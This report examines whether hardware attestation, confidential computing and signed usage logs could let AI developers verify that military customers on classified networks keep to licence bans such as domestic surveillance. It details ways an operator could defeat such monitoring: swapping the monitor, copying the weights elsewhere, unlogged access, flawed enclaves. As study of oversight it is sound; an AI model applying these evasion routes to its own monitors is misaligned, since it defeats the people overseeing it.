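# Hardware attestation and cryptographic usage logs for AI models run on classified government systems

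## What a developer can see once its model runs on a classified network

Developers, the companies that train large AI models, license some of these models to military and intelligence agencies, which run them on classified networks. The licences can ban certain uses, such as mass surveillance of a country's own residents. Developers call these bans "red lines". A developer can look for breaches on its commercial service because requests pass through systems it operates. On a classified network, however, the agency controls the computers, and secrecy law bars it from showing most of what happens there to anyone without a clearance.

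Hardware attestation and cryptographic usage logs might let a customer show that it keeps to the limits without revealing any of that content. Attestation is a chip's signed report of what software a machine has loaded. A cryptographic usage log is a record of a machine's activity that makes later changes to it detectable. Engineers developed these and related techniques mostly for cloud privacy, software licensing and treaty verification. How much they could add to a military customer's AI licence depends first on what the developer can already see.

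### Classified networks and impact levels

The US government classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage their disclosure would do, and keeps separate networks for them. The Pentagon's SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and a network called JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. Neither has an ordinary connection to the public internet. This separation is usually called an air gap, meaning that a system has no network connection to the outside world. In practice, staff bring in software on inspected discs, and approved machines called cross-domain devices check some files and pass them between networks of different classification. The customer decides what crosses in both directions. Much commercial software reports back to its maker over the internet, but it cannot do so from these networks.

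The Pentagon has a second scale for cloud computing, the Impact Levels, which set how strong a cloud's protections must be for the data it holds. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and a Level 6 cloud must run on infrastructure separate from the provider's public service. The Pentagon's published cloud security guide defines no higher level; "Impact Level 7" is an informal label for systems above Secret. Anthropic's model, Claude, won approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but that approval does not cover classified data. For classified work, Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

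A cloud can be air-gapped. Amazon and Microsoft operate data centres for Secret and Top Secret work that are cut off from the internet, and agencies rent computing there much as businesses do from ordinary clouds. So when a developer describes a deployment as "cloud", its headquarters staff may or may not be able to connect to it.

### Three ways to deploy a model

A developer keeps the most control when the model runs in a cloud where the developer also operates the safety stack, meaning the filters, monitoring and classifiers around the model. Classifiers are programs that score requests or answers for signs of misuse. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026), OpenAI described such an arrangement with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI said that it runs the safety stack in a "cloud-only deployment" and that engineers and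 safety researchers with clearances would stay involved.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national-security users, on contractors' platforms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz names the data-analysis company Palantir as one of these contractors in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026). The contractor builds the model into its own product and agrees to the developer's usage policy. Analysts and officers use that product, perhaps on a cloud run by another company, so one or two other companies are between the developer and the user.

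An agency can also take the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and run them on its own disconnected machines. These may be a room full of servers or a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, which engineers call an edge device. The developer's role then ends with delivery. Anthropic's arrangement with contractors comes close to this. The district court found that Anthropic's role in Pentagon deployments is limited to providing the model to the Department or to a prime contractor.

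As a safeguard, OpenAI refuses to put models on edge devices, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need them there. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks the restriction makes no difference, because a model used in such a weapon would run in the cloud anyway. The restriction rules out only those autonomous weapons that can't rely on a data link. A drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio needs its software on board, but a model in a distant data centre could control a drone with a dependable connection.

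### What Anthropic told the courts

The most detailed public account of what a developer can see comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a California court struck down the label in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it under a different statute in September. The Pentagon had accused the company of being able to disable or alter Claude during an operation. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the D.C. Circuit therefore told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery.

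Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its answer of April 22, says that under existing arrangements, once Claude is in a classified Pentagon environment, the company cannot access it or see how anyone uses it, and has no technical means to change it or turn it off. There is "no back door or remote kill switch". The company also cannot operate or read any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A deployed model is static, so its behaviour changes only when someone installs a replacement, which the government tests before approving. By this account, Anthropic can shape what Claude does for the Pentagon only before operational use begins.

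The district court also found, in its August ruling, that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called that policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

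Anthropic had an incentive to say that it could neither monitor nor control its models once deployed, since its defence depended on that claim. The claim deserves weight because the Pentagon had the opposite incentive and did not rebut it in the California case. At a hearing on March 24, S&P Global reported, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed Claude, and conceded that he had no evidence the company could update it without consent, though he said an audit was under way. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, warned in a March 17 declaration that it might shut Claude off. He did not repeat that warning in his declaration a week later, and the government later argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. In the Washington case, Michael did list ways the company could still affect its models after delivery,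 and mentioned engineers with clearances. Anthropic replied that such engineers get access only from the Department and work under the Department's oversight.

The court dispute was over interference, but the ruling also describes what Anthropic can observe. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, according to the ruling, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic says that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. It receives no comparable information from the Pentagon's systems. Logs there may well contain signs of misuse that Anthropic, the one company with a contractual interest in them, cannot see.

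All of Anthropic's information about its models on classified networks comes from people. The Pentagon tests each new model and sends the company feedback and requests. An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation, and the Pentagon later held the question against the company. These channels provide little information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts that Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

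### What OpenAI says it can check

OpenAI claims it will be able to see much more. In February it wrote that its deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers. Its three red lines prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

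This was a forecast, made the day after the two sides reached their agreement. No court or opponent has tested it, whereas the Pentagon's lawyers could test Anthropic's account. OpenAI did not explain where the classifiers' results go or who may read them. The agreement covers classified environments, so anyone who opens a flagged request presumably needs a clearance and could not describe the request to colleagues who lack one. Updating a classifier means installing new software in such an environment, and an expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he is a competitor and wrote the memo within hours of the deal.

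The contract might settle some of this. In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government fully redacted a section of it headed "System Oversight". The heading doesn't make clear whether the section gives OpenAI a right to inspect use or describes how the Pentagon supervises a system it has bought.

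The papers released for Google and for Elon Musk's company xAI have no such section. This does not show that those companies accepted weaker terms, because the release covers four developers but includes a contract for classified networks only for OpenAI. The Intercept was still waiting for the other developers' equivalent contracts.

### Reconciling the accounts of Claude Gov

In early March, before Anthropic's court filings, Mowshowitz described the company's classified deployment differently. He was answering OpenAI's suggestion that other developers had stripped out their safeguards and relied on usage policies. Drawing on public and private sources, he reported that Claude Gov had a full safety stack. The model refused some requests, external classifiers could refuse others or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. He said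 he did not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed any of this or the Pentagon merely allowed it.

Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish Anthropic from its cleared employees. A cleared engineer in a government facility may see a great deal, but only with the Pentagon's permission, and may not take that information out. Anthropic as a company can therefore truthfully say that it has no view of prompts. Timing may explain some of the remaining conflict, since the brief's denials concern models in operational use, and engineers who help install and test a system could well see queries before that stage. The model can still refuse requests on a classified network because training builds refusals into its weights.

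The sources' account of the classifiers is harder to reconcile with the court's findings. A monitor that flags requests for later analysis fits the court's description of recorded risk scores, if the government does the analysis. A classifier that refuses requests does not fit, because the court found that Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene. The sources may have been describing another deployment, such as one at an intelligence agency, or an earlier configuration, or they may have been wrong. The court's finding is safer to rely on, since the sources are unnamed and the opposing side did not dispute the finding. As far as the public record shows, software on the Pentagon's side scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic receives none of the results.

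The same distinction applies to OpenAI. Its cleared staff may be able to verify a good deal, but the executives who would decide whether to end the contract hear only what those staff can legally tell them. That might be only a yes or no, or nothing at all if secrecy rules forbid it.

### Hashes and digital signatures

If people cannot carry the information out, perhaps a machine could produce a statement that reveals nothing secret and that the developer has reason to believe. Every proposal of this kind uses two tools from cryptography. The simpler is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. A widely used standard, SHA-256, turns any input, from one word to a model file of several hundred gigabytes, into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same input gets the same characters, and nobody knows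 a feasible way to find a second input that produces them. A developer can therefore record the hash of its model before delivery, and anyone who later holds a copy can use it to check that not one bit has changed. However, a hash does not hide an input that can be guessed. An outsider who suspects that a secret prompt consisted of a certain person's name can hash the name and compare the result with the prompt's hash.

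A digital signature shows which key signed a message and whether the message has changed since. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code from the message's hash, and anyone can check that code with the public key but can't use it to make a valid one. Suppose a machine on a classified network signs the line "Model A answered 12,000 requests in March". If an official changes 12,000 to 9,000 before the line leaves the building, the signature no longer matches and the developer can tell that the line was changed. But an official who can use the secret key can sign the false number himself, and if the machine miscounts, its signature on the wrong total is still valid. Whether the developer can trust the number therefore depends on who controls the key and the machine.

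Claude Gov's monitor shows the limits of these tools. The Pentagon could sign the monitor's file of risk scores and send Anthropic the file's hash every month, which would reveal almost nothing. Anthropic could then detect later changes to the file, but it would still not know whether the monitor had run on every request, whether the model in use was the one it delivered, or whether a high score marked forbidden surveillance or the foreign-intelligence work that Anthropic's policy allows.

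## What would have to be true for permitted use to be verified

Verifying permitted use would require more than closing the gaps in the Claude Gov example, and a hypothetical case makes the full list of conditions easier to test. Suppose a developer licenses a model to an intelligence agency for translation and logistics, and the licence bans domestic surveillance. The agency runs the model on 64 AI processors it owns, in a building with no outside network connection. Once a month it sends the developer a usage receipt, a signed statement that describes the processors' work without revealing its content. In the March receipt, the agency states that nobody used the model for domestic surveillance.

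Parts of the invented case resemble real agreements. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four developers cover logistics and military intelligence, according to documents The Intercept obtained. OpenAI's agreement does not go as far as the invented one. OpenAI wrote in a March 2, 2026 update that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services.

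The small number of processors matters because much of the research on verifying AI use concerns treaties between states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider operations that occupy thousands of chips for months. They doubt that power sensors would detect a small deployment, because its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblowers would reveal it, because so few people need to know about it. They think security features inside the chips, or devices that tap the data passing between chips, might still work.

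### Seven premises

The developer can rely on the March receipt only if seven things are true. If any is false, the agency may still have kept to the licence, but the receipt does not show that it did.

1. The hardware that produces the receipt is genuine and unaltered. Suppose a technician has extracted a chip's secret signing key. An ordinary laptop can then sign whatever the agency likes.
2. The hardware runs the agreed model and the agreed monitoring software. Suppose the agency swaps the monitor for one that scores every request as harmless. A genuine chip will sign those scores.
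3. No other copy of the model runs elsewhere. Suppose an officer copies the weights to eight processors in the next building and does the surveillance there. Every line of the receipt for the 64 is still accurate.
4. The record includes every use. Suppose analysts can also reach the model through a second program that writes nothing to the log.
5. The record can distinguish permitted from forbidden use. Suppose the log contains 40,000 entries reading "translate from Spanish". The messages could come from a foreign army or from families in Texas.
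6. The receipt reveals nothing classified. Suppose it gives daily totals by language, and requests in one language triple the week before a secret operation. The agency's security staff would have to stop it from leaving the building.
7. The receipt reaches the developer, who can act on it. Suppose the agency sends eleven clean receipts and withholds the twelfth for a "security review". Or suppose the twelfth arrives and shows a breach, but the developer has no means of stopping the model.

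Five of these premises bear on whether the agency's statement is true. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 77 percent sure that all five hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level of confidence that a verifier might accept. To reach that level, the developer would have to be about 98 percent sure of each premise.

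That arithmetic applies better to accidents than to deliberate cheating. An agency that meant to cheat would choose the method least likely to expose it, so a scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. Even perfect chips would not improve detection if an officer could move the weights to hardware the scheme doesn't monitor.

Verification may well be weakest against copying of the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips. Monitoring what people ask a model therefore gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the clusters that could run it. An intelligence agency has plenty of other computers and is unlikely to give a software supplier an inventory of them. The alternative is to stop the weights from leaving the 64 processors, which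 relies more on the hardware.

Unrecorded use has a precedent in American surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and the FBI searches the results for Americans' messages. Since 2024 the law has required agents to record a reason and get approval for each such search, and it has required the Justice Department to audit the searches. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the department learned in August 2024 of a filtering tool that let agents search without a recorded reason, approval or an audit. The center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the department reported shutting the tool down in early 2025. It adds that the press has since described a similar tool in use at the FBI, with counterparts at the NSA and CIA.

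*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the FBI searches that the Justice Department reviewed. That figure can be correct even though it covers only logged searches. Just Security goes further and says the overall rate for 2024 and 2025 is unknown. Hashing or signing the log would not have helped, because the FBI never logged the missing searches.

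Even a complete record may not settle whether a use was permitted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that a ban on any text about cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations, which requires a more sophisticated classifier. A ban on domestic surveillance is similarly hard to enforce, and its wording can add to the difficulty. OpenAI's amended contract says the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman asks whether this covers information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of a broader task. A classifier cannot resolve that question if the two sides' lawyers disagree about it.

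### Four tasks under one name

People use "verification" for at least four tasks, and a system that does one of them well may do nothing for the others.

One condition is that the developer can identify the software running on the system. Remote attestation is meant to make this possible from a distance by comparing hashes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that could confirm, among other things, that safeguards against military use were in place. Such a receipt would show that a filter was present, but not that it judged any request correctly.

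Verification would also require accounting for the amount of use. The same paper describes "compute accounting", in which an operator adds up receipts for everything its chips did to prove that they did nothing else. In March, 64 processors have a total of 47,616 processor-hours. If receipts for work and idle time explain 47,000 of those, the remaining 616 would be enough to run eight processors for three days on undeclared work.

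Accounting can extend to the type of computation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that an AI chip drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the operator tried five ways of disguising it. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate sensors on 64 chips would produce about 175 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably.

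A sensor like this might reveal that the agency was secretly retraining the model to refuse less, if the agency let someone attach it and supplied genuine recordings of normal work. It could not show whether the model was translating a foreign general's email or an American's, because both tasks are inference.

Telling them apart means judging the purpose of use, a task that technical proposals often leave to others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster, but explicitly sets aside the questions of which work the rules should allow and whether the declared work complies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an example closer to the invented case, a biology laboratory that wants to reassure outsiders about its chips without revealing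 its research. But the laboratory's sample claim, that it is not training powerful AI models on its data, concerns the type of computation, while the agency has to show whose messages it translated and why.

The last task is preventing forbidden use, for example with a classifier that blocks a request before the model answers. OpenAI's classifiers might do this, though they too would have to distinguish requests by purpose. Tillipman thinks such technical controls may be the most meaningful protection available, since they can stop forbidden use as it happens. But she notes that the Defense Department does not want such limits. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

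### After a breach comes to light

If a system only detects breaches, someone still has to respond to them. In nuclear inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, which decide on penalties. A developer would have to do both jobs, against a customer far more powerful than itself.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, though it does not expect to need to. Kat Duffy argues in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that this makes walking away the only way to enforce the contract. She writes that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away, but the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

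Tillipman's criticism is that by the time a company ends a contract, the use it objects to has already happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, the company must usually keep working during a dispute, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money. She also cites a Washington Post report that the military had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, adds that OpenAI's right to terminate depends on undisclosed terms about notice, time to fix a breach, and dispute resolution.

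Termination is weaker still on a disconnected network, because the 64 processors would go on translating until somebody at the agency deleted the weights. The developer would then need further evidence of the deletion.

Detection would still be useful because a developer with evidence could refuse to supply the next version of the model, which matters to a customer whose copy does not improve on its own. The developer could also go to court. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's constitutional rights, but could claim a breach of its own agreement. A developer could also start with milder steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand a pause or impose partial penalties.

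### Who needs convincing

The developer may not be the best recipient of the evidence. OpenAI wrote in principles published in July 2026 that it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It wants government oversight officials to oversee that use, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), these principles cover its existing Pentagon work. They are compatible with February's promise of independent verification if the company's classifiers supply the inspectors with evidence, but they give the government the main responsibility for oversight.

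The agency's own inspectors have clearances, so secrecy hardly limits what they could learn from a receipt. They can read a suspicious translation and question staff about anything odd, but they need assurance that the log is complete and unedited. Their conclusions tend to be narrow. When Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's Section 702 searches, the office found improvement. But its review covered only one year, and it would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", as Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports.

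Legislators can order such reviews and change the law afterwards. They care less about any one translation than about whether abuse is systematic, and a well-chosen sample may be enough to determine that, as long as the agency did not choose it. The developer can ask a question on suspicion alone, but to end a contract it needs proof that would survive a legal dispute in which the other side holds nearly all the evidence.

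The public has the least information. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document the Pentagon released that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then retracted this within hours. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract omits it. In the later contract for classified networks, the government blacked out the text under the same heading. Outsiders therefore cannot establish which model the two sides agreed on, let alone whether a given machine runs it.

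*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a scale for such differences. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The Decoder describes the lowest level as roughly current practice and the highest as "treaty-grade". An inspector with access to the building might accept a low level, but a developer without access would need one near the top because it has no other way to detect deception.

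In 1977, according to a study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency provisional figures for how much missing nuclear material matters, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, with what probability, and how often they may raise a false alarm. A developer and a government agency could write four equivalent figures into an AI licence. The threshold for a violation would be the hardest to agree on, because the licence would have to specify how many Americans' messages amount to surveillance, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium.

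## Remote attestation and confidential computing

Remote attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts in each chip and that even the chip's owner cannot read. Because only the chip can sign with that key, its report bears directly on two premises behind the March receipt: that the hardware is genuine and that it runs the agreed software. The report covers only the machine that signed it, so it cannot show whether another copy of the model is running elsewhere. A developer can partly address this by delivering the weights encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to a machine whose report is satisfactory.

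### How a machine produces a report

RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion, perhaps by sending a secret. In the invented case, the agency's servers are the attesters and the developer is the relying party. Either the agency or the developer could run the verifier, and the choice matters a great deal.

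The process has six steps.

1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret signing key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code built into the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software hashes the piece after it, and so on up to the program that runs the model. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
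4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, its security settings and the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the maker's root key, and confirms that the maker has not revoked any of them.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the agreed software ought to produce.

Many systems keep the measurements in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition works like this:

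new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

A tampered program cannot erase the record of its own loading, because an earlier stage hashed it before it ran, and the program has no feasible way to restore the expected value.

Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors, offer attestation for virtual machines (software imitations of a whole computer) through TDX and SEV-SNP, respectively. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the processor generates the measurements, and a separate protected program confirms that they came from the same server before signing them. AMD gives each chip its own certificate, which can be traced to an AMD root key.

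Large models mostly run on GPUs, which are separate chips and need their own attestation reports. NVIDIA, the leading maker, has built attestation into its GPUs since the Hopper generation. Red Hat (2026) explains that in Hopper and the later Blackwell chips, the GPU checks its own firmware before the operating system can communicate with it, to guard against tampering by the device's owner. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the information a verifier gets: whether the nonce matches, whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and which driver and firmware versions are present. Intel documents a setup in which an Intel service checks the server and an NVIDIA service checks the GPU.

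None of these standard measurements identifies the model. The GPU's report covers firmware and drivers, and the server's report covers the software it started with, which may be a general-purpose program that loads whatever weights it receives. To identify the model, that program has to hash the weights and put the result in the report. Intel's reports have a field for such extra data, which can also hold a public key whose matching private key never leaves the protected memory. The developer would then know that any usage receipt signed with that private key came from the program it approved.

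Even a complete set of hashes helps a developer only if the developer knows what the hashed software does. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, note that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret it.

### Keeping the operator out

A chip's signed report is of little use if an administrator can change the software immediately afterward. Trusted execution environments are designed to prevent such changes. The processor encrypts the memory a protected program uses and stops the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. It also disables the debugging tools an administrator could normally use to pause a program and inspect it. Running workloads this way is called confidential computing.

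The earliest of these environments protected single programs and had too little memory for large models. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's GPUs extend the protection to the chips that do most of the calculation. Size still causes some difficulty because, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its Hopper chips, a protected virtual machine can use either one GPU or all eight GPUs in a particular type of server. The agency's 64 processors could form eight such servers. NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between GPUs in the eight-GPU arrangement to gain speed, so data crosses those links unprotected inside the server.

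Speed is no longer a strong objection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance at 98 percent of that of an unprotected system, so the 64 processors would do the work of about 63. This is the seller's headline figure, and the slowdown for a particular model may differ. Purely mathematical methods of computing on hidden data are far slower. According to Forough and colleagues, they make a computation take between 100 and 10,000 times as long.

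Most confidential computing was built to protect a customer from whoever operates the machine. In its *Security Model*, a typical example, the AI developer Cohere promises customers that neither the cloud company nor a Cohere insider can read their data while the model processes it. In the hypothetical case, the agency is both customer and operator, so it already controls its own secrets. The developer needs protection instead, because its weights and monitoring software are on machines the agency operates.

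The memory encryption works the same way whether a cloud company or a government agency runs the hardware, but the agency may have less to lose by cheating. If caught, it might lose one supplier, while a cloud company could lose all its customers. The agency also has unlimited physical access to the chips, which is a serious weakness discussed later under customer-owned hardware.

Chip makers have begun to sell the technology for this reversed situation. In June 2026 NVIDIA published a design for developers that want to install their best models on customers' premises without letting the customers steal them. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer does not see inputs or outputs. NVIDIA describes the model as protected from both the owner of the data and the operator of the machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as users of its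 technology to protect weights on business customers' premises. The design does not cover guardrails, the software that limits what a model may do, so a developer that wanted to enforce a use limit would have to add its own monitor to the approved software.

### Conditional key release and the second copy

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure. The developer builds an image containing all the software that will run in the protected virtual machine, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the measurements that a machine must show. The customer starts the virtual machine on its own hardware. A verifier sends a nonce and checks the reports from the server and GPU against the policy. If they pass, a key service sends the decryption key over a secure channel into the protected memory, where the program decrypts the weights and starts accepting requests. The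 key service withholds the key if the firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off, or the evidence is old.

If the model's weights are encrypted, an officer who copies the files to another building cannot use them until a key service releases the key. Processors running altered software would fail the service's attestation check. Genuine processors running the approved image might pass, but the second copy would then run with the same monitor as the first, and the key service could record the release. A stricter policy could release the key only to listed chips, since each AMD chip, for example, has its own certificate.

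The developer therefore needs control of one key rather than an inventory of the agency's computers. This is a large improvement, but the approach fails in several circumstances.

If the developer has already delivered an unencrypted model to the agency, encrypting the next version does not stop the agency from using the copy it has. An old model may be good enough for sorting through messages.

The approved software can also have a flaw that leaks the weights. If researchers find one, the developer must remove the flawed image from the policy, or an attacker can start that version, receive the key and extract the weights. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". The developer can change the policy within minutes on a connected system, but on a classified network someone has to carry the change in and install it.

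Once the key is in protected memory, the developer cannot take it back. Some designs check the machine only when it starts. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, for example, treats a single processor check at startup as sufficient for the boot process and leaves continuing checks to the application. A server that passed in March could still be running in June, even if the developer no longer wanted to supply the agency. The key service can refuse a key at the next restart, but the agency decides when to restart the server.

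Finally, the agency could use the model's answers to train another model. Encryption would not prevent this, because the agency is entitled to the answers. The imitation would probably be worse than the original, but it would have no monitor.

### Where to keep the key

The fullest public treatment of the key's location is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It covers the model's owner, the data's owner, and the service provider that operates the computers, each of which treats the others as possible attackers. The paper proposes deploying protected models in several places, including customers' own premises.

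The design centres on a small loader program that runs in a trusted execution environment. The loader contains no secrets, so all the parties can inspect its code. It receives the encrypted weights, proves its identity to a key service, and gets the decryption key. It then decrypts the weights and runs the model, and must do nothing else with the weights or the prompts.

If one party alone compiles the code after both have inspected it, that party could slip something in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file whoever runs it. Each side builds the loader separately and compares the results. This would suit a military customer particularly well. The Pentagon told a court that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update, and a reproducible build would let its engineers check that the loader and monitor matched source code they had read. They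 could not check the weights this way, because nobody can read weights as they would source code.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's key-management system, but the provider has physical and network access to it, and anyone who took over the developer's cloud account could get the key by editing the access policy. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, which removes that danger but requires a secure connection between the two sites. The third option is to run the service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves protected memory. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that the paper cites, in effect requires this third option for models that need protection from the most capable states.

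An air gap rules out a live connection to the developer's machine. The cloud provider's system might exist in a classified cloud, but the developer would not control it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service, and only software policies protect the key, the host can decrypt any weights it obtains.

The remaining option is to keep the key service inside the protected environment. However, some of these environments have no permanent storage of their own, so a key kept in protected memory is lost when the power goes off. The paper suggests using an environment that never shuts down, but says this complicates the engineering.

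The developer could also deliver the model's key by courier. The loader creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed report, which staff carry out on a disc. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model's key so that only that loader can read it, and sends the result back. These are the same steps as in the paper's online procedure, but nobody appears to have tested them by courier on a classified network. The developer would keep full control, but the agency would need a new exchange every time a server restarted. If the disc's round trip through security took two weeks, a power cut would stop the translation work for that long.

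A military customer would be unlikely to accept a delay in restarting an important system while it waits for the developer's consent. Storing the key locally would avoid the delay, but the customer could then restart the model without that consent. A tamper-resistant key module might offer a compromise, with the developer setting the policy and the agency holding the module. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes this division, in which the developer controls the policy for the model's key and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. The developer's control then depends on how well the module resists tampering by its host.

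### A working prototype

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report no measurements, but Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built and tested a related system in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They wanted to let an outside auditor test a developer's model when the developer will not hand over its weights and the auditor will not reveal the test questions, in case the developer trains the model to pass.

In one protocol for auditing AI models, a trusted execution environment starts from a public software image and signs a report that includes a new public key. The developer uses the key to send its encrypted model to the environment, and the auditor uses it to send the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that binds together the model's hash, the test's hash, and the score. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log. Later, when a user sends the model a question, the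 environment can sign the answer as coming from the model that received that score.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are trusted execution environments without GPUs. They compressed the model to save memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. For comparison, they ran an uncompressed copy on an ordinary cloud GPU.

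| | Protected, 4 processor cores | Unprotected, 4 processor cores | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

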